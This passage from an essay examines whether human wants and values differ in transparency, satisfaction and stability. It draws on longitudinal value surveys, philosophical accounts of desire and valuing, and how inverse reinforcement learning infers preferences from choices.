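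| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found value priorities "highly stable" over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at about age 50 and less stable afterwards.

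Group averages changed most among the young. The Dutch millennials, who were about 21 on average in 2008, came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The oldest generation hardly changed. The importance of hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change in any generation, although millennials consistently valued hedonism much more than their elders did. Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences between older and younger adults come mainly from when they were born.

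Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed eleven years of data from the same panel but emphasised different results. They report few differences between cohorts, and that universalism becomes more important throughout life. In two German panels, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that all the groups of values kept changing up to the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. So people's values probably aren't fixed by early adulthood, though researchers haven't settled how much of the difference between a person of 25 and one of 65 comes from ageing.

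Each person's ordering of values was fairly constant. Over twelve years the average profile correlation in the Dutch panel was 0.61, but a quarter of people had correlations below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their order. The average also overstates how constant people's own priorities are, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles would be somewhat alike. Among the adolescents, average profile stability was 0.66 overall but only 0.45 for the part of the profile that distinguished each teenager from the others.

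### How measurement error hides change and stability

The correlations in the table don't fall steadily with time. The Australians' correlation after two years was lower than the young adults' after four, though the young adults' values should have been less settled. Differences between questionnaires may explain much of this. The Dutch panel uses an older list of values by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which researchers have matched to Schwartz's. Panel members' scores for stimulation depend on their rating of a single phrase, "an exciting life".

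Anyone answering such a question may misread it, hesitate between two numbers or be in a bad mood. These accidents differ from one occasion to the next, so they pull the correlation down even if nobody's values have changed. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If researchers know it, they can estimate what the correlation would have been without the error:

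> corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability the first time × reliability the second time)

If a scale's reliability is 0.8 on both occasions, an observed correlation of 0.65 implies a true correlation of 0.65 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.81. Many value scales are less reliable than that. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, the reliabilities of the 19 scales in a revised portrait questionnaire ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 and averaged 0.69. At 0.69, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 0.94.

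Reliabilities like these come from comparing people's answers to similar questions at one sitting. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) uses another method, which depends on how fast correlations fall as the years pass. Error does the same damage after one year as after twenty, while real change accumulates. If people change at a constant rate, then:

> observed correlation after *t* years = reliability × (stability over one year)^*t*

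The psychologist E. Lowell Kelly began following engaged couples in the 1930s and tested their values again twenty years later. Scores for religious values correlated at 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over twenty. The correlation fell by only a fifth in the extra nineteen years, which implies a stability of 0.988 a year, or 0.89 over ten years. Social values were the least stable, at an estimated 0.67 over ten years.

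The two methods give different results for the Dutch panel. The scales with more than one question had an average reliability of about 0.69, and correcting for this raises their twelve-year correlation from 0.45 to about 0.64. The other method uses the decline in correlations over time. These averaged 0.53 over one year and 0.44 over twelve, which implies a stability of about 0.98 a year, or 0.81 over the twelve years. Kelly's data also gave high stabilities by this method.

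The gap between 0.64 and 0.81 depends partly on what we count as error. Suppose Mira has a bad week and gives low ratings to everything to do with other people. Her answers agree with one another, so the first method treats the low score as real. The second method treats it as error because it has disappeared by the following year. If Mira really cared less about other people that week, the second method counts a real but brief change in her values as error. The higher figure describes the level people return to, and their values could move quite far from it in between.

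The second method also assumes a constant rate of change, and it can overestimate stability. For one of the personality studies that Replication Index reanalyses, it gives a stability above 1, which is impossible. Even a high yearly stability allows a lot of change over time. At Kelly's rate for social values, 0.961 a year, the correlation without error would be 0.45 after twenty years.

Some of a person's values are also more constant than others. Lake and colleagues had people pick the most and least important value from each of 21 sets of five, then estimated how stable each value was depending on how important people considered it. For power through wealth, the correlation over two years was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Most values followed this pattern, while personality traits such as sociability were about equally stable at every level. If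 someone cares a great deal about money, we can be fairly confident that she still will in two years, but if she cares little, her score is likely to change.

Caring for people close to one was an exception, with a stability of 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentiles. Lake and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone feels pressure to look after family and friends, so their answers may reflect the norm as much as their own priorities. This complicates Mira's case, because her care for her sister is a value of this kind.

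All these figures come from people who stayed in the panels. Only 24 percent of those who answered the Dutch questions in 2008 took part in all seven rounds, and the Australians who dropped out were younger and cared more about stimulation and hedonism. People whose lives are in upheaval may be more likely to stop answering surveys, in which case these figures overstate how constant values are.

### What happens when life changes

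In *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer reviewed studies of 25 adult samples and found that values had moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Changes were small and rarely matched what theories predicted. This suggests that stable circumstances are not the only reason values last.

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't treat this average as a single effect. War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94 standard deviations on conservation values, but this estimate comes from three samples. Exercises designed to change people's values changed self-transcendence and self-enhancement by about 0.5.

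Pop and David also included studies that tracked people over time with no particular event in between. The passage of time alone was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46, depending on the group of values, and education with changes of 0.23 to 0.32. So education can't explain much of the change among students, who would have got older anyway. All four groups of values also show positive effects, which is odd because opposed values should move in opposite directions. The figures probably reflect how far scores moved in either direction, in which case random error alone would produce some apparent change.

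Some changes in values after an event may also be temporary. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people who migrated from Russia to Finland and found that their values changed after the move, then partly changed back. If the study had stopped after the first follow-up, the change would have looked more lasting than it was.

### Wants and values by the hour

The relevant timescale for wants is much shorter. In *Everyday Temptations*, Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany devices that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, people reported whether they wanted something or had wanted something in the past half hour. They had a current desire at about half of the signals and a recent one at another quarter. They reported 7,827 desires, or between five and six per person per day. Desires to eat, sleep or drink were common, and the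 strength of desires varied a good deal.

The signals came about two hours apart, so the study gives only a rough idea of how long each desire lasted. It shows that wants come and go within a day, but because it ran for only a week, it doesn't show whether the person who wanted coffee most often that week would still rank first ten years later.

Psychologists have sampled values in the same way. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* separates a person's lasting priorities (value traits) from how important each value is to her in a particular situation (value states). Researchers signal people several times a day and ask what they have just been doing and which values mattered to them as they did it. Mira might report that hedonism mattered when she was choosing a dessert, and that caring for others mattered when she was on the phone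 to her sister.

Skimina and Cieciuch, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, report ratings of this kind for 13,873 actions by 374 people. When people had chosen what they were doing, the values that mattered together at that moment were mostly neighbours on Schwartz's circle, but the circle didn't appear when they hadn't chosen. This is good evidence that the values in the questionnaires are related to what people care about as they act. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021) describes three weeks of sampling, five to seven weeks apart, in which the pattern of relations between value states stayed the same. That could be true even if each person's own priorities had changed.

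Values, then, also come and go when measured by the hour. Personality is similar. In 2001 William Fleeson found that how talkative or organised a person was varied widely over a few days, but that their average in one week closely matched their average in another. To answer the portrait questionnaire, people have to say what a character like them cares about in general, which encourages them to do this kind of averaging first. Hofmann's participants reported desires one at a time, so comparing the two kinds of study has the same flaw as comparing Mira's care for her sister with a single lunch.

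A low value state doesn't show that the value has weakened, either. Filling in a tax return may mask Mira's care for her sister, as bedtime masked the father's attachment to his watch.

### Steady answers to abstract questions

Some of the constancy may come from how generally the questions are worded. One portrait for benevolence, reproduced in *Beyond stone and timber*, describes someone who wants to help the people around them. If Mira fell out with her sister for good and became devoted to a new partner, she could give the same answer as before, although the person she cared about most had changed. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, note that critics have called value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. A person may rank freedom above security in general but put security first when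 choosing a school for her child.

A stable answer could also reflect a stable self-image. Someone who has thought of herself as kind since she was twenty may keep giving the same answer while becoming less kind. This worry is reasonable because, in the studies of motives by Köllner and Schultheiss, the motives people reported were only weakly related to the motives in their stories.

However, the abstractness of values can't fully explain their constancy. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) compared people's values with their attitudes to more specific matters, such as marriage, income differences and euthanasia, and found both fairly stable. Vague wording would also tend to make answers less reliable, because people could read a question differently each time. Vague wording probably hides changes in whom or what a person cares about better than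 changes in how much she cares about other people at all.

### Expecting to stay the same

People seem to expect their present values to last. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. They asked some people to answer Schwartz's questions about values as they would have ten years earlier, and others to answer as they expected to in ten years. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 28-year-olds with the recollections of 38-year-olds. Throughout adulthood, the older group reported more change than the younger group predicted.

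In another part of the research, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week.

The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers found that remembered changes in personality agreed reasonably well with a panel study that followed people for about ten years, but they had no similar check for values. The 28-year-olds and 38-year-olds also belonged to different generations, which may have changed at different rates.

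A prediction of no change can be sensible even for someone who knows she will change. Suppose each of Mira's scores is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. Her best guess for every score is the one she has now, so she will predict no change, although every score is certain to change. To show that she was under an illusion, researchers would have to ask how much she expected to change in either direction. The concert prices avoid this problem because nobody had to predict a taste, but people might also pay more for a favourite band because they can easily picture the evening.

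### Learning to care

Everyone in these studies could rate the values they were asked about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses values that a person can't properly assess until she has them. Having a first child may teach a woman what it is like to love her own child, which she couldn't have learned from other people's descriptions. It may also change her values, and she might stop caring about a career that used to be central to her life. She can't decide whether to have a child simply by working out how good each future would be for her, because she doesn't know what motherhood will be like and it may change the values she would judge it by. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

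Measured changes after such events are usually modest. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2018 that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, but a shift in average scores is much less than becoming a different person. Small average changes are still compatible with Paul's argument, which requires only that some people's values change greatly and that nobody can tell beforehand whether their own will.

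Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects that people seldom acquire a value in a single leap. A student signs up for a course in music appreciation because she hopes to come to love classical music. At first it bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake. She has some idea that the music is worth hearing, and she knows that her idea is a poor one. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it rests on a value she expects to understand better later. Over several years she hears more in the music and her reason becomes the music itself. (Callard treats this as acquiring a value rather than discovering one that was there all along.)

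It is hard to say when the student begins to value music. If valuing is desiring to desire, as Lewis holds, she values it on the first day. She doesn't yet meet Scheffler's conditions, because she feels almost none of the emotions that go with valuing it. Her value could therefore look constant on Lewis's definition during the years when she is still acquiring it on Scheffler's.

People also pick up values without trying to, from parents and friends. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people pick them up from recommender systems too. Comparing the student's scores before and after wouldn't show whether she had worked to acquire her love of music or drifted into it. The change might not show up in the Dutch panel at all, since the nearest item is "a world of beauty", which she could have rated highly before she had ever listened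 to a quartet.

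## Whether wants and values are two kinds of state or one

When Callard's student finally listens to a quartet for the sake of the music, she may have acquired a different kind of state from her wish for chocolate, or just another desire with a different object. Philosophers have debated this mostly in discussions of free will. People sometimes deliberately do what they think they shouldn't, and it is natural to say they acted against something of their own.

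### Wanting what one doesn't value at all

Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that valuing and desiring are independent sources of motivation. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. In Watson's view, both want to do something to which they assign no value, not even a small amount that other considerations outweigh.

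Ashwell suggested that to desire a thing is for it to look good to you. Someone who holds this view could reply that the act looks good to the mother for a moment, as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal. That is hard to believe of a drowning, though it may be true of the squash player.

Unvalued desires can last. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Although they persist, he doesn't see them as any reason to have sex. A man who chooses celibacy because he finds it more fulfilling may have equally strong desires, but he thinks sex has some value and that he is giving it up.

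On Watson's account, whether a want reflects a person's values depends on where it comes from, not on what she wants. Mira may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished. A want reflects her values if it comes from her judgment that something is worthwhile, but hunger, anger and upbringing can produce wants regardless of what she judges. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it, and feel guilty, after deciding that there is no reason to stay married. Her aversion may last as long as a value, but Watson doesn't count it as one.

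Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this definition, people can usually say what they value. Watson therefore distinguishes sharply between wants and values, but his account doesn't support the idea that values are hard to know. His example of the devil-fearing man also shows that a want can last for years.

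Watson thinks that to value something is partly to want it, so he doesn't completely separate values from wants. If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, we would conclude that she didn't hold it. Some values also depend on appetites. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and might feel a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and removed their hunger. Mira may therefore value her lunches as well as want them.

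The requirement that people be able to state their values seems too strong. In *The Object of Desire*, Platts imagines an outsider who joins a community and comes to feel drawn to one of its rituals, such as polishing the car on a Sunday morning, before he can say what is good about it. Platts thinks many of us are in this position with many of our desires.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt had already proposed a theory that needs only desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He describes a drug addict who hates his addiction but has an irresistible craving. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition because it is about which of his other desires should lead to action. It explains why the addict can say that the craving drives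 him against his will, although the craving is his own.

Another addict may have the same conflict but not care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to small children and animals. A third addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt wasn't defining values, and he allows that second-order volitions can be capricious. David Lewis did define valuing in terms of second-order desire in 1989, in a sentence quoted in Tenen's *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (2022): "valuing is just desiring to desire." Michael Smith, as Tenen notes, treats valuing as a belief that one has a reason, which would make it a different kind of state from a desire. Lewis also distinguished what a person values from what is a value, which he defined in *Dispositional theories of value*, roughly, as something we would be disposed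 to value under ideal conditions.

One of Frankfurt's examples is awkward for Lewis's formula. A doctor who treats addicts wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to take it. He desires to desire the drug but doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis could answer that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake, and the doctor wants the craving only as a means.

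These theories are compatible with a great deal of ignorance about one's own desires. Frankfurt includes desires that people are unaware of or mistaken about, and he thinks people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about their other desires.

Watson's main objection is that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to refrain, a further desire about these two adds to the conflict but has no special authority to settle it. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires too, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire would be open to the same objection.

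Frankfurt had anticipated this, saying that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson replied that if being decisive means only refusing to consider higher orders, it is arbitrary. If it means more, then the commitment gives the desire its special status, not the number of levels. Watson also thought that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. On this view, when Mira is tired on a Sunday, she would ask herself whether her sister needs to hear from her.

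In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decisive person to someone checking a sum. She could go on checking for ever, but once she is confident of the answer, it isn't arbitrary to stop. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he added that a person can be satisfied with a desire, meaning she has no interest in changing her attitude towards it. This satisfaction isn't another desire, so it needs no further endorsement. These replies largely answer the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but they give up the idea that desires about desires are enough. A person might also be satisfied in this way only because she was too exhausted to object.

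Watson's theory has a related weakness, which he acknowledged in his introduction to *Free Will*. The conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* could have second-order volitions that always take effect. The same problem affects Watson's account because conditioning can give people judgments about what is worthwhile as well as desires.

### Caring without a verdict

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), hold that to care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it, that is, to want it for its own sake. This requires neither a judgment nor a second-order desire. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. The principles Huck would state in a cool moment favour turning Jim in, and he reproaches himself for not doing so. Watson's definition therefore gives the wrong result if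 we think that Huck values Jim's freedom. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, Huck can care about Jim throughout their journey without recognising that this is what moves him.

Schroeder's theory of desire makes such ignorance unsurprising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that Schroeder traces to the brain's dopamine system. If Mira desires that her sister get well, then learning that her sister has improved would tend to strengthen whatever habits of thought and action led to the improvement. Mira's urges, pleasures and wandering attention are usual effects of the desire but aren't part of it, so she can have the desire for years, including at times when she feels nothing.

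The theory has some odd consequences. A creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. The theory also seems to imply that addicts care enormously about their drugs. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that addictive drugs trigger the learning signal directly, so an addict's behaviour makes her desire for the drug look stronger than it is.

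If they are right, Mira's liking for a good lunch and her care for her sister can be states of the same kind that differ in object and strength. This is the simplest of the theories, but it doesn't easily explain Watson's devil-fearing man. He seems to strongly want sex for its own sake, so the theory implies that he cares about it, but he would say that he merely suffers from wanting it.

### Attraction, and two ways to end a desire

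Heathwood's two senses of "want" may seem to match the distinction between wants and values. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full, your friend eats it, and you never regret your choice. In the behavioural sense, you most wanted your friend to have the slice, and your behaviour reveals this as what you valued. But only the thought of eating it yourself attracted you, and that attraction was your want.

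However, Heathwood adds that ideals can attract people too. Someone whose feelings are more in line with her values might be pleased to see her friend eat, and no longer find the slice appealing. Her value would then involve attraction. By contrast, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good in it. He wants to turn on radios in the behavioural sense, but he is not attracted to doing so and does not value it. Heathwood's distinction therefore applies within both wants and values.

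Heathwood doubts that it matters whether we count these as two states or as one state with two measurements, its influence on choice and its attraction. As long as either measurement can be zero, we can translate one description into the other. We could likewise say that every desire has some degree of endorsement, which may be zero, instead of separating wants from values. But Watson thinks wants and values have different sources, which implies that they would respond to different things. Mira would still be hungry if she became convinced that eating at noon was pointless, but her wish to support a charity should disappear if she became convinced that it was a fraud.

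Another difference Platts considers is what a person would accept instead of getting what she wants. As a young man, Augustine prayed for chastity, "but not yet", because he wanted his lust satisfied and not merely cured. Platts uses a distinction from Stephen Schiffer to explain when a cure would be enough. Some desires supply their own reason, as an itch supplies the reason to scratch. If the itch is unpleasant and scratching it brings no pleasure, making it go away is just as good. Other desires respond to something the person thinks is good whether or not she desires it, and losing the desire would make her less likely to bring that good about.

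On a busy day Mira might happily take a pill that stopped her feeling hungry, but she wouldn't take one that stopped her caring about her sister, who would be just as ill and have one less person looking after her. This test separates hunger from care rather well, but it doesn't separate wants from values in general. A woman who wants a child would refuse a pill that removed the wish. Augustine didn't want to lose his lust yet, and it was presumably not a value. Schiffer's distinction is between two kinds of desire, so it doesn't support the view that values are something other than desires.

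### The sick friend's groceries

The dispute over Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* is about how much attraction matters to having a value. One reader valued helping sick friends but was annoyed by the thought of shopping for a sick friend. This reader seems to have a value without the appeal that Wentworth looks for.

Wentworth could say that the reader was imagining the wrong thing. When he pictures the mathematical theory he hopes for, he at first feels a mild "ugh", because he has tried to develop one and failed. It appeals to him once he sets this aside and pictures the finished theory. Likewise, the reader may find the thought of the supermarket dreary but enjoy the thought of the friend eating a proper meal.

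This wouldn't work in every case. One commenter said that having a room to sleep in was among the things he cared about most, but that he felt very little when he thought about it. Another pointed out that a new relationship feels much more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, though by then it may matter far more. If appeal fades once people are sure of having something, it behaves as Mitchell-Yellin says desires should. That would support the view of Steven Byrnes, a reader who thought Wentworth was describing desires.

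Another commenter compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. Each hates himself for being drawn to something that others condemn, so a test based on appeal treats them alike. The commenter thought that the addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, while the gay man only believes that he doesn't want to want men. This resembles Frankfurt's theory, with the addition that people can be wrong about their second-order desires. But the men's own reports can't show which of them is wrong, so we would need some other way to tell.

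Wentworth and Watson also disagree about where a value can come from. Byrnes described a 12-year-old girl who is thrilled by a style of dress because older teenagers wear it. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if it appeals to her in itself, however she came to like it, but not if she is mainly anxious to be liked. For Watson, a liking she absorbed from other people would count as a value only if it survived her own judgment. Wentworth and Lorell treat feelings only as evidence of values, so a person can discount some feelings but doesn't have to approve of the rest.

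Much of this dispute is about how to use a word. The example of the sick friend is still relevant, because people do give up an afternoon for things that don't appeal to them, and feel guilty if they don't. An account of values that left out such cases would miss much of what people mean when they say they care about someone.

### Do the three contrasts go together?

If wants and values were two kinds of state that differed in transparency, satisfaction and constancy, we would expect most cases to be clearly one or the other. The table includes several invented cases, as well as the cases of Katherine, who wondered whether she wanted another child, and Woody, who hadn't realised that he cared about order.

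| Case | Does the person know of it? | Does satisfaction end it? | Does it last for years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish for a gin and tonic | Yes | Yes | No |
| A craving for company that a man hasn't noticed | No | Yes | No |
| Katherine's wish for another child, if she has it | Not at first | Yes | It can |
| A teenager's two-month devotion to veganism | Yes | No | No |
| A parent's standing desire that her child do well | Usually | No | Yes |
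| An avowed commitment to honesty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Woody's care for order | No | No | Yes |

Only the desire for a gin and tonic fits the usual description of a want, and only Woody's care for order fits that of a value. The other examples each depart from these descriptions in some way. The craving for company is hard to detect, but that doesn't make it a value. The parent and the honest person know what they care about, yet their caring lasts.

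Whether a state survives being satisfied is separate from whether it is constant. Each vegan meal leaves the teenager as committed as before, but she loses interest after changing schools. Katherine's wish to have a baby, by contrast, could last for years and end when she has one.

Cases chosen to make a point can't show how often one contrast classes a state as a want while another classes it as a value. Satisfaction and constancy probably go together fairly often, because a desire that ends when satisfied won't last long if it is easy to satisfy. Having a child is harder than getting a drink, which may be most of why the wish for a child lasts years and the wish for a drink lasts an hour.

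### What "occurrent" and "standing" explain

The table compares a single episode with lasting dispositions, as did the example of Mira's lunch and her care for her sister. Suppose we replace the wish for a gin and tonic with the drinker's liking for gin, which makes her want one most Fridays. She knows she likes gin, one glass doesn't end the liking, and she has had it since she was twenty. The liking has the same entry as the commitment to honesty in every column.

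The distinction between occurrent and standing desires therefore explains most of the contrasts in satisfaction and constancy without assuming a second kind of state. It explains less about transparency. A standing desire usually gives a person less to notice, but the man who craved company failed to notice an occurrent desire, and people can easily report standing commitments they have often talked about.

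It also doesn't explain why honesty is a value and a liking for gin usually isn't. Someone could lose her taste for gin and think no harm had been done, but if she values honesty, she can't be as relaxed about no longer caring whether she lies.

That leaves the person's own attitude to what she wants: whether she regards it as worthwhile and would be sorry to stop caring about it. Watson is right that a desire can lack this attitude entirely. That doesn't make the attitude merely a judgment, because the woman who judged death metal to be good didn't value it, and Huck cared about Jim against his own judgment. Scheffler's account, or Kubala's version without the belief, handles these cases better because it treats valuing as a cluster of dispositions. Desires can be part of that cluster but don't make up all of it, so a value is more than a long-lasting desire.

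Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. This man might have a neighbour whose sexual desires are just as strong and come back just as often, and who has known about them for just as long. The three contrasts would not distinguish the two men's desires. But if someone offered both men a pill to remove these desires for good, the first man would take it and the neighbour, who thinks they are part of a good life, would refuse.

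## What behaviour shows about a person's wants and values

Someone who could offer a pill would soon tell the devil-fearing man from his neighbour. Most observers have only a record of what people do. To work back from it to what they want, an observer has to assume something about how wants lead to choices. Programs that do inverse reinforcement learning usually assume noisy-rational choice, in which a person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

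> P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β sets how closely her choices follow the rewards. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as it rises she comes closer to always picking the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several justifications for the formula. One is that it assumes nothing about how she chooses except that she does well enough on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out this justification in detail.

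When there are only two options, A and B, a little algebra turns the formula round:

> ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds. It is 0 when a person picks each option half the time and positive when she picks A more often, so a program can count her choices and calculate how much better A is for her than B. For long sequences of choices, the program tries a reward function, calculates how someone with those rewards would behave, and adjusts the rewards until the predicted behaviour matches her recorded choices.

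Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the calculation gives only differences between rewards, since adding 100 to the reward of every option would not change anyone's behaviour. It also can't separate β, which measures how carefully a person chooses, from the size of the rewards, because a careless chooser facing large rewards behaves like a careful one facing small rewards. The method can still be very useful. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a program learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

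### Lunches and requests for help

Travellers probably want much the same from a route at the end of a trip as at the start. Mira's wants change faster. Suppose people offer her food 20 times when she is hungry and 20 times when she is full. She accepts 19 of the offers when she is hungry and one when she is full. Her sister also asks for help now and then, and Mira agrees nine times in ten, however recently she last helped. The table sets β at 1 and the reward for refusing at 0.

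| Occasion | How often she accepts | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer of food | 50% | 0 |
| An offer of food when she is hungry | 95% | +2.94 |
| An offer of food when she is full | 5% | −2.94 |
| A request from her sister | 90% | +2.20 |

Mira accepts half of the food offers she gets, so a program that assumes food has one fixed reward for her estimates that reward at 0, meaning she is indifferent to food, though she hardly ever is. The estimate also depends on when people happened to make their offers. If three quarters of the offers had come when she was hungry, she would have accepted about 73 percent of them, and the estimate would have been +0.97.

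A program that keeps track of when she last ate recovers both +2.94 and −2.94, a reversal we would expect from the homeostatic model of hunger. These two figures also fit the record far better, making her 40 answers nearly 400 million times as probable as if she had tossed a coin each time. The program can find the reversal only if someone has recorded her meals.

Each figure in the table compares an option with its alternative. Accepting a sandwich takes no effort, whereas helping her sister may take Mira an afternoon, so we shouldn't conclude that a hungry Mira cares more about lunch than about her sister.

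The available options can also distort the estimates. Suppose Mira likes soup and salad equally and chooses each half the time. If the canteen puts out a second pot of the same soup, the formula treats it as a third option and predicts that she will choose salad only a third of the time. If she still chooses salad half the time, the program will infer that she prefers it to soup by 0.69. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a formula that accounts for how similar the options are, and it gave more accurate estimates of reward in simulations.

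### Traces of a want and of a value

In this example, we can recognise hunger by its timing. Mira's interest in food falls after a meal and then recovers, while her readiness to help her sister stays the same. Timing is a good sign of satiation, but other things can look like it. If Mira spends all Saturday driving her sister to appointments and refuses another request that evening, she may just be tired. Timing also can't help us recognise a want that a person has never satisfied, such as Ben's two-month wish for skates.

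Consistency across settings is another sign of a value. We might expect Mira to help her sister at home, at work and on holiday, though not always in the same way. According to psychological research summarised in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), values affect behaviour indirectly, for example by directing attention, and people seek out situations that suit their values. Mira may have moved closer to her sister so that her sister could ask for help. A program that counted only her answers to requests would not record that move.

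A habit can be just as consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that habits save people the effort of planning, and that people may go on acting on choices they worked out long ago. So Mira could keep ringing on Sundays for a while after she had stopped caring. Social pressure can have the same effect. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. If Mira's mother is in the room whenever her sister asks for help, the 90 percent could reflect love or fear of disapproval. Mira's response to requests that nobody else hears about would be better evidence.

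What a person will give up or put up with to get something shows how much she wants it. Suppose Mira agrees to help her sister 90 percent of the time when it involves no travel and 80 percent of the time when it takes an hour's drive. The hour's drive lowers the log-odds that she agrees by 0.81, from 2.20 to 1.39. At that rate, she would be as likely to refuse as to agree if the drive took about 2.7 hours. This figure doesn't depend on β, so hours of driving are a better unit than log-odds for comparing how much she wants to help her sister with how much she wants other things.

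People also go to great lengths for things they don't value. An addict may cross a city for a drug that he wishes he didn't want. A value can also look weak because acting on it would take too much time or effort. Someone with two jobs may refuse a drive that she would gladly make on a free afternoon.

What a person will accept as a substitute helps to show what she is after. If Mira usually rings her sister on Sundays and her phone breaks, she might write or ask a neighbour to look in on her sister if she cares about her. If ringing is only a habit, she may wait until she has a new phone. If she rings to keep up appearances, she will prefer a substitute that her relatives can see. Hungry people accept substitutes too, so willingness to substitute doesn't by itself indicate a value. It is most useful for ruling out habit, but it can only be observed when Mira can't ring as usual, which seldom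 happens.

Some values don't show in a person's behaviour because the person has never had occasion to act on them. De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one.

### People who are misinformed or change their minds

Noisy-rational models of choice allow for random mistakes, but many human mistakes aren't random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about their values. They build particular kinds of mistake into the model of a person, so that a program can estimate the person's mistakes and preferences together.

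A person's behaviour can also reflect false beliefs or a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward that is *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth about $3.23 and $3.44, so she would rather wait the extra day for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

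Some people expect such reversals. In a simple map that Evans and colleagues use, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. A detour made to avoid temptation is about as strong evidence as behaviour can give that someone doesn't endorse one of her own wants.

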